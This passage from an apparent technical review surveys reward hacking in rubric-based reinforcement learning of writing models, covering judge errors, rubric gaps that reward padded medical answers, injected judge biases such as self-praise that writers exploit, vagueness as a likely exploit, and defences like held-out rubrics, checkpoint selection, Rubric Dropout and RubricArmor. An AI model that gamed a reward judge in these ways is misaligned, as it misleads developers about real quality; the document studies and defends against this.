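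RL-XAR is partly protected from these errors because its judge gives marks from 0 to 10, so a half-met criterion can get half marks. But its criteria also combine several demands in one description, so a judge may overlook one. The paper writer's gain also appeared with GPT-5.6 as the judge, so judge error is unlikely to be the main cause unless both judges make the same mistakes.

### A warning from the writer's own probabilities

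Running a panel of strong models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs no judge.

The method relies on the fact that a model can often follow a rubric well when it is shown one. The panel gave the untrained medical writer 0.75 out of 1 when its instructions included the criteria and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the criteria above 0.38. The aim of training is for the writer to answer as if it had read the rubric.

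To measure how far it has got, the researchers show the writer the rubric and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same writer finds those answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{without}}_{ij}-\ell^{\text{with}}_{ij}\right]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The result is normally negative and moves towards zero as answering with the rubric and answering without it become more alike. For instance, a value of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it.

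In the four main runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judges, the measure stopped improving midway through training, but the training reward did not show this, because it peaked at or near the end.

For the medical runs with the weak judge, the researchers also calculated how much panel reward was lost by stopping at the wrong time. Stopping where the self-internalisation gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward across all three writer sizes. Stopping where the training reward was highest lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap was the better guide to when to stop, but stopping late lowered the panel reward only slightly.

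The measure also depends entirely on the rubric. If the rubric favours bad writing, a writer that learns to write badly will narrow the gap, and training will appear to be going well.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The medical run with the strong judge is the better test of the rubric itself, since judge errors were less common there. The three panel models compared answers from the trained and untrained writers in pairs. They preferred the trained writer on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained writer on 78.4% when they judged without them.

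The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why only completeness improved. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% to those that penalise errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

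The writer improved on the more heavily weighted criteria. The share of required-content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many content criteria an answer met. The writer seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

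These results have important limits. The judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness and count false claims, so they were applying a general standard rather than reacting freely. No people took part in the comparison. The researchers trained each writer only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the criteria would fix the problem.

The overall rating fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained writer won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

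The length penalty in RL-XAR would have blocked much of this padding, but a writer can still neglect anything else that the rubric omits.

### How soon a writer finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a writer has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

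$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean reward comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and $b$ is 1 if the text has the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on following instructions and on answering health questions.

The writer exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploitation to the point when the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

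| Task | Favoured feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher, probably because GRPO reinforces everything in a successful answer, including the feature.

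There were only six runs, and the bonus was large (the researchers counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5), so the step numbers don't predict when a writer would exploit a natural bias. The pattern is still worrying for rubrics learned from expert prose. If a judge overrates a mannerism common in good drafts, the writer could pick it up early, while its prose is improving in other ways and nobody has reason to suspect it.

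Every writer that exploited a bias did worse on the main test for its task than writers trained on the clean reward. The health writer that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before any training. On WritingBench, the untrained model scored 4.5, the two writers trained on clean rewards scored 4.4 and 4.1, and the six that exploited a bias scored between 3.3 and 4.0.

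Arena-Hard scores, which come from a language model's pairwise comparisons, often didn't reflect the damage. The instruction-following writer that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for its cleanly trained counterpart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favor the habits the writers had learned.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in the training logs, without access to the clean reward. Its best version came within 16 steps of the start in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the writer adopted the set format only gradually. Two simpler monitors each missed three of the six runs. Every run contained a single strong bias, so the start would probably be harder to find with a subtle mixture of biases.

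### Generated rubrics that reward bad answers

RL-XAR generates a new rubric for each of thousands of passages, too many for anyone to read. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often generated rubrics reward answers they shouldn't.

Each task consists of a few documents and a question that can't be answered from them, so an honest writer has to say so. One language model writes a rubric for the task, and another writes an answer designed to score highly on it. The rubric fails if this answer makes a claim that the evidence doesn't support and still scores at least as well as a prepared honest answer.

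One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents contained no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer that stated this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models.

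| Source of the rubrics | Failures on 150 tasks | Failures on 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, the best model | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, the worst on the full set | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst on the hard tasks | 18% | 98% |
| Reference rubrics that follow the evidence conditions | Not reported | 0% |

The researchers chose the hard tasks because earlier generated rubrics had failed on them, so the middle column is a fairer estimate. The reference rubrics show that the hard tasks can be graded safely if the rubric includes the right conditions. Adding explicit safety guidance to the instructions for the rubric-writing models didn't close the gap. The optimiser in RL-XAR has a similar instruction to look for genuine quality.

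The failure rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the evidence. Three versions of this check gave failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same set of 45 rubrics and answers. Unanswerable questions also differ from story continuations, and Qin and colleagues didn't train a writer on the rubrics. A developer therefore can't use their percentages to work out how many RL-XAR rubrics are faulty.

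The gap between a rubric's scores for expert and model text doesn't show how the rubric would score a text written to exploit it, which a writer may learn to produce over a long training run. A rubric can therefore score expert text well above model text and still give its highest score to a bad text that wasn't in any of the expert-model pairs.

### Why vagueness is the likely exploit for papers

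The rubrics in the Scale AI study mostly rewarded answers for including things, and the writer trained on them produced long, crowded answers. A writer trained on the first rubric that Li and colleagues learned for papers could instead score well by being vague. Under that rubric's instructions, a detailed passage with misplaced facts must score below a "slightly generic" one that keeps to its section. This risk is an inference from the criteria, and Li and colleagues don't report how specific the generated sections were.

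The rubric penalises vagueness, but only lightly. The precision criterion has 10% to 15% of the weight and gives a mark of 5 to writing that is vague or slightly off, which lowers the total by 0.5 to 0.75 points compared with full marks. A single misplaced detail limits the scope mark to 5, which lowers the total by at least 1.75 to 2 points. The other criteria narrow this difference somewhat by taking marks off for generic filler, but they can also widen it by penalising misplaced detail again.

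Suppose the writer has two drafts of an introduction, scored here with invented marks. One describes the problem exactly but includes a detail that belongs in the methods section. The other has nothing misplaced but is so general that it could introduce many different papers.

| Criterion | Weight | Exact draft with one misplaced detail | Vague draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope discipline | 0.40 | 5 | 10 |
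| Selective synthesis | 0.30 | 7 | 6 |
| Conciseness | 0.20 | 8 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 8 | 5 |
| Rubric reward | 1.00 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

Most readers would prefer the exact draft and cut one sentence from it, but GRPO would reinforce the vague draft. The difference in penalties also makes it safer for the writer to leave out every doubtful detail, because it can't always predict whether the judge will mark a detail as misplaced.

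The search for the first rubric was unlikely to expose this weakness. Muse Spark's competing sections were crowded, so they probably included few vague ones that could have beaten the experts' sections.

The trained writer's score on the second rubric fell and then recovered, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. If vagueness was the fault, training on that rubric may have largely corrected it. The researchers also preferred the trained writer's sections in their blind comparison, which would be surprising if the sections had become empty.

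Two tests would settle the question. In the first, which tests the rubric, an editor replaces the specific statements in 50 expert introductions with general ones of the same length. For example, "Existing parsers fail on nested tables" might become "Existing methods struggle with complex inputs". If the vague versions score as high as the originals, the rubric still allows a writer to score well with vague statements.

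The second test would show whether the writer has used it. Readers who know the field see a generated introduction without its title or any names, together with five papers on similar subjects, and say which paper it belongs to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The test should include introductions from the human authors and from the writer before training, after the first round and after the second. The human introductions provide a baseline, because good authors leave out detail too. If the trained writer's rubric reward had risen but readers matched its introductions to the right paper much less often than the authors' own, the writer would have gained reward by saying less.

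### How training changed the style of the stories

The stories provide direct evidence that training distorted the prose. Li and colleagues measured twelve surface features in human continuations and those from Qwen3.5-27B. The last column is for a writer trained with an additional reward, explained below.

| Feature | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
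| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Variation in sentence length (standard deviation) | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Letters per word | 4.28 | 4.31 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| Share of words with seven or more letters | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Share of words used only once | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
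| Commas per 100 words | 7.74 | 8.33 | 6.12 | 6.73 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Share of dialogue | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Training with the rubric reward doubled the writer's average sentence length. On average, a 300-word continuation would have about 11 sentences, compared with 18 from a human author. The writer also used fewer paragraphs, typically of about 85 words, roughly twice as long as the human authors' paragraphs.

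Semicolons changed similarly, from too few to too many. Eight of the twelve averages moved further from the human values, three moved closer and one stayed the same. The rubric score rose sharply over the same training run.

The prose may still have improved. The researchers strongly preferred the trained writer's stories to the untrained model's, and variation in sentence length, which affects rhythm, moved much closer to the authors'. But the task was to match the voice of an existing story, and readers would probably notice if the sentences became much longer halfway through a scene. Neither the rubric nor the judge did enough to prevent this.

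Li and colleagues don't print the story rubrics, so it's unclear whether the criteria or the judge was responsible. The criteria may not mention sentence length, or they may ask for a match with the author's style that the judge can't assess precisely. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation because they found language-model judges much less reliable on measurable features of style than on content and general quality.

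### Correcting the style with a code-based reward

A short program can count words and semicolons exactly. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the rubric reward by a factor based on how closely the draft matched the author's passage on the twelve features:

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{rubric}}\times\frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12}s_f$$

To score a feature, the program first calculates how far the draft is from the original:

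$$z_f = \frac{|x_f-h_f|}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $x_f$ is the draft's value, $h_f$ is the value in the human passage for the same context, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation across human passages. The score then depends on this distance:

$$s_f = \begin{cases}1 & z_f\le 1\\[2pt] 1-(1-m)\dfrac{z_f-1}{3} & 1<z_f\le 4\\[2pt] m & z_f>4\end{cases}$$

A draft loses no points if its sentence length is within one standard deviation of the author's. Beyond that, the score falls steadily to a minimum, $m$, at four standard deviations. Li and colleagues don't give the value of $m$. Sentences that are too long lower the score as much as sentences that are too short by the same amount, so the writer has no reason to overshoot.

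The penalty for one bad feature is small. If the other eleven features are within the limit, the factor can't fall below 11/12, so even extremely long sentences would reduce the reward by at most about 8%. But GRPO compares drafts of the same passage, so a penalty this small can still change which of two similar drafts it reinforces.

The correction worked well for the worst distortions. The average sentence fell to 19.7 words, the number of paragraphs rose to 5.7, and semicolons almost matched the human rate. Ten of the twelve averages were closer to the authors' than they were with the rubric reward alone. The two measures of varied vocabulary got slightly worse, and dashes, question marks and exclamation marks were still much too rare.

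The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the writer could earn the same score with sentences of 20 words as with sentences of 27. The very long sentences seem to be a drift that the rubric reward did not stop, rather than the source of the writer's high score.

The average factor rose only slightly with the code-based reward, from 0.68 for the untrained model to 0.71, and fell to 0.61 after training with the rubric reward alone. Individual drafts must still often have differed from the passages they were meant to match, even where the overall averages were close. The human score of 1.00 comes from comparing each passage with itself, so it is not a realistic target. Another passage by the same author would usually score lower.

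The program also rewarded the same twelve features that the researchers then measured, so we should expect some improvement. A writer could match all twelve and still produce dull or incoherent fiction, and Li and colleagues don't report having readers compare stories written with and without the extra reward. They suggest using the expert-model gap to choose the features too, but leave most of that work for later. Such a search could pick out mere mannerisms, as a search for rubrics can.

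## Checking a training run and limiting reward hacking

The training reward rises whether the writer is improving or exploiting the rubric, so a developer needs measures not used in training. The developer also has to save copies of the writer during training, called checkpoints, because the last version may not be the best.

### Four checks

The costs below are rough estimates for checking one version of a paper-section writer on 100 passages. They assume five criteria and about 10,000 input tokens per call. They use the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices given in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

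| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family, same rubric | Credit that the training judge gives by mistake | Faults in the rubric, and errors both judges make | $17 |
| A rubric not used in training | Gains that exist only on the training rubric | Faults that both rubrics share | $17, plus about $120 once to learn the rubric |
| A model's comparison without a rubric | Problems that the rubric ignores | Qualities that language models judge badly | $8 |
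| Blind reading by experts | Most faults a reader can notice in one passage | Small changes, and faults that show only across many texts | 33 hours for 200 comparisons |

A second judge doesn't have to be a large model. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with their panel, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria, almost as often as the version six times its size. Qwen3-30B agreed on only 62% of the medical criteria, wrongly crediting 37% and wrongly rejecting 1%. A writing model can learn to exploit undeserved credit, so a developer should count the two kinds of error separately.

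**Another rubric.** A held-out rubric can reveal that the writer has learned to satisfy only one rubric, which a better judge can't. The paper writer had this problem after its first round of training. A held-out rubric works best if the developer learns it from different expert works. It loses some of its independence each time the developer uses it to choose between versions, so a second held-out rubric should stay unused until the end. With several rubrics, the developer can apply the worst-score rule that Li and colleagues used.

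A language model can also compare two drafts without a rubric, using only its general judgement. In the medical experiment, this showed that the trained writer's answers had become worse overall while their rubric scores rose. For prose, both drafts should come from the writer, one from before training and one from after. Judges without a rubric tended to prefer generated paper sections to expert ones, so a comparison with expert text could mostly measure that bias. Even when both drafts are generated, the judge may mark the trained writer down for sounding more like an expert, so a poor result is a reason to read the drafts but not enough reason to stop the run.

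Expert readers can notice faults that the rubric leaves out. These readers should come from outside the team, because people who know the rubric tend to apply it. Someone also has to read many outputs together to catch openings that repeat across them.

The first three checks take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Between checkpoints, the self-internalisation gap or an agent that reads the training logs, like the one Wang and colleagues built, may give an earlier warning.

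### How many blind comparisons are needed

Suppose experts really do prefer the trained writer's text 60% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to tell this from chance is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference. This requires about 200 comparisons.

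| Comparisons | Chance of detecting a 60% preference |
|---|---|
| 18 | 9% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 200 | 79% |
| 300 | 93% |

RL-XAR needed only 18 comparisons for papers because the preference was so lopsided, at 16 to 2. A test of that size would usually miss a smaller improvement.

The formula assumes independent verdicts, but verdicts from the same reader tend to be correlated. If each reader judges $m$ pairs and the correlation between their verdicts is $\rho$, the developer should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten pairs per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the required $n$ rises from 194 to about 370. Using more readers with fewer pairs each would reduce it.

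### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a writing model for 500 steps and saves a version every 100 steps. Experts then compare 200 passages from each saved version with passages the model wrote before training. All scores are out of 10.

| Step | Training reward | Second judge, same rubric | Held-out rubric | Experts preferring this version |
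|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | – |
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| **200** | **6.6** | **6.1** | **6.5** | **136 of 200 (68%)** |
| 300 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| 400 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 112 of 200 (56%) |
| 500 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 97 of 200 (48.5%) |

A developer who looked only at the training reward would keep the checkpoint from step 500, whose writing the experts rate no higher than the untrained model's. The second judge's scores would lead to the same mistake because they never stop rising. They do fall further behind the training reward over time, so some of the later reward is undeserved. Scores from the held-out rubric and from the experts both start to fall after step 200, so the main fault is probably in the training rubric.

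The developer should keep step 200. Its lead over step 500 is 19.5 percentage points, about four times the standard error. Its lead over step 300 is two points, which could easily be chance. Still, the held-out rubric shows no benefit from the extra 100 steps, and the writing gets worse soon afterwards. If the choice matters, experts can compare steps 200 and 300 directly.

Because the developer picked the best of five results, the 68% also needs confirming on new passages.

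At ten minutes per comparison, the experts in this example would spend 167 hours reading. Running the automatic checks first and giving the experts only two or three promising versions would reduce that time. The writer from step 500 is still useful because its text shows the fault most clearly. The developer can learn the next rubric from that text and resume training from step 200.

### Rubric Dropout

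Keeping an early checkpoint limits the damage once a writer has begun to exploit the rubric. Rubric Dropout tries to make the rubric harder to exploit.

A criterion such as "well organised" appears in many rubrics and counts at every training step. Once a writer discovers that a tidy bulleted summary satisfies it, training reinforces the habit on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore remove a random fraction $f$ of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted mean of the rest:

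$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the mark on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All the answers to a prompt are marked on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO's comparison between them would be unfair if one were marked on accuracy and another on tone. The selection changes at each step. Evaluation always uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

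On average, dropout doesn't change which answers score above their group, but it makes some rewards less steady than others. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which answer $i$'s total weighted mark exceeds the group average, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the same difference for its mark on criterion $k$. If each criterion drops out independently, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

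Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria dropped at random, the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

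They tracked four quantities during training:

| Quantity | Definition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | Score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It falls after a peak |
| Proxy–gold gap | The training judge's score minus the gold score | It widens |
| Overclaim fraction | Share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects | It rises |
| In-domain reward | Full-rubric score on the training tasks | It falls, which could mean that dropout is only slowing learning |

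They measured the first three every 20 steps on questions outside the training data. The change in the gap matters more than its size, because a judge that always scores ten points too high raises its whole curve but can't make the other judge's scores fall.

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Without dropout, the largest medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. On science, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

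The table shows average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Task | Writer's parameters | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

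Dropout hardly changed in-domain reward. For the largest writers, 50% dropout lowered the overclaim fraction from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

The medical gains may be noise, because the researchers ran nearly every set-up only once. They ran the 4-billion-parameter medical writer with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1%, slightly below the writer without dropout. None of the medical gains exceeds this 3.1-point difference. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest science writer are less likely to be noise.

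Even there, dropout only reduced the decline. With 50% dropout, the science writer peaked at 69.8% and finished near 53%. The writer without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so keeping its best checkpoint would have been far better than training to the end with dropout.

Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best. At 60%, the medical writer did slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

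A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes the requirement only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. Block Dropout added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the gold score in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two medical runs, and both block runs scored below the stronger one.

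### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's faults in place. A different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults and repair them before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. **Find a weakness.** A language model writes an answer that passes every criterion but seriously fails the task. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the failure is real and serious.
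2. **Repair the rubric.** Another call to the model revises the criteria so that they catch the failure.
3. **Verify the repair.** The flawed answer must now fail at least one criterion, and a reviewer must agree that the valid criteria are still there.

One rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the location. Repair ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

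The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The gain didn't come from adding criteria, since the rubrics hardly grew, with the average on one benchmark going from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

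The team then trained three small writing models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with four other ways of generating rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor's lead over the next best method was only 0.3 points. GPT-4.1 judged all these tests, and no human readers took part.

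The confirmation step seems to matter. When the researchers based repairs on unconfirmed weaknesses the model had described, overall accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat answers, it fell to 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for the unrepaired rubrics. Repairing imagined faults can evidently make a rubric penalise good answers.

RubricArmor uses the same underlying model to write the flawed answers, confirm the failures, make the repairs and review them, so a fault the model doesn't detect can pass every stage. It also relies on the reviewer to detect unfair new criteria, rather than scoring a good answer before and after each repair. Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, though these are needed only once.

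### Using these defences with rubrics learned from expert text

Neither team tested its method on rubrics learned from expert prose. Dropout looks like the poorer fit because RL-XAR's rubrics have only four to six criteria, and a rubric with four could lose only one at a time. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so half of a rubric's criteria still covered a good deal.

This might achieve little. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate vagueness, the vague draft scored 7.7 under the full rubric, while the exact draft, which had a misplaced detail, scored 6.5.

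| Criterion dropped | Exact draft | Vague draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope discipline | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Selective synthesis | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Conciseness | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Precision | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The vague draft still wins in three of the four cases. Dropping scope discipline reverses the result, but it also removes the main criterion that penalises sections for trying to summarise the whole paper. With several learned rubrics, a developer could instead drop a whole rubric at each step, though this would need testing. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so it probably would not have corrected the long sentences in the stories, which the code-based reward did correct.

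RubricArmor is more promising because it looks for flaws that a rubric doesn't penalise, but it would need two changes. First, it should count a rubric as weak when a flawed text scores above the expert text, rather than only when the flawed text gets full marks. Expert sections averaged only 5 out of 10 under the first learned rubric, so requiring full marks would miss many weaknesses. Second, the developer should repair the meta-prompt, because repairing thousands of separate rubrics would take a lot of work.

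If the search finds that vague introductions score well, the obvious fix of requiring more content, such as the paper's main results, could undo the expert-model gap. The initial meta-prompt included a similar requirement, and its rubrics scored experts 4.2 points below the model.

The invented introductions used earlier to compare two rubrics show how quickly this could happen. Under the learned rubric, the gap was 2.5 points. On a criterion that asked for the main results, the expert got 2 and the model 9. If a repair gives that criterion a share $w$ of the total weight and shrinks the others in proportion, the new gap is

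$$2.5(1-w)-7w = 2.5-9.5w$$

The gap disappears once the new criterion has about 26% of the weight.

A safer repair would base the score on whether the section's existing statements are specific, without requiring more of them. The developer can check the repair by running the earlier test, which compares expert passages with vaguer copies, on passages not used in making the repair. The repair is acceptable if the expert original scores higher than both the vague copy and the model's version in most cases.
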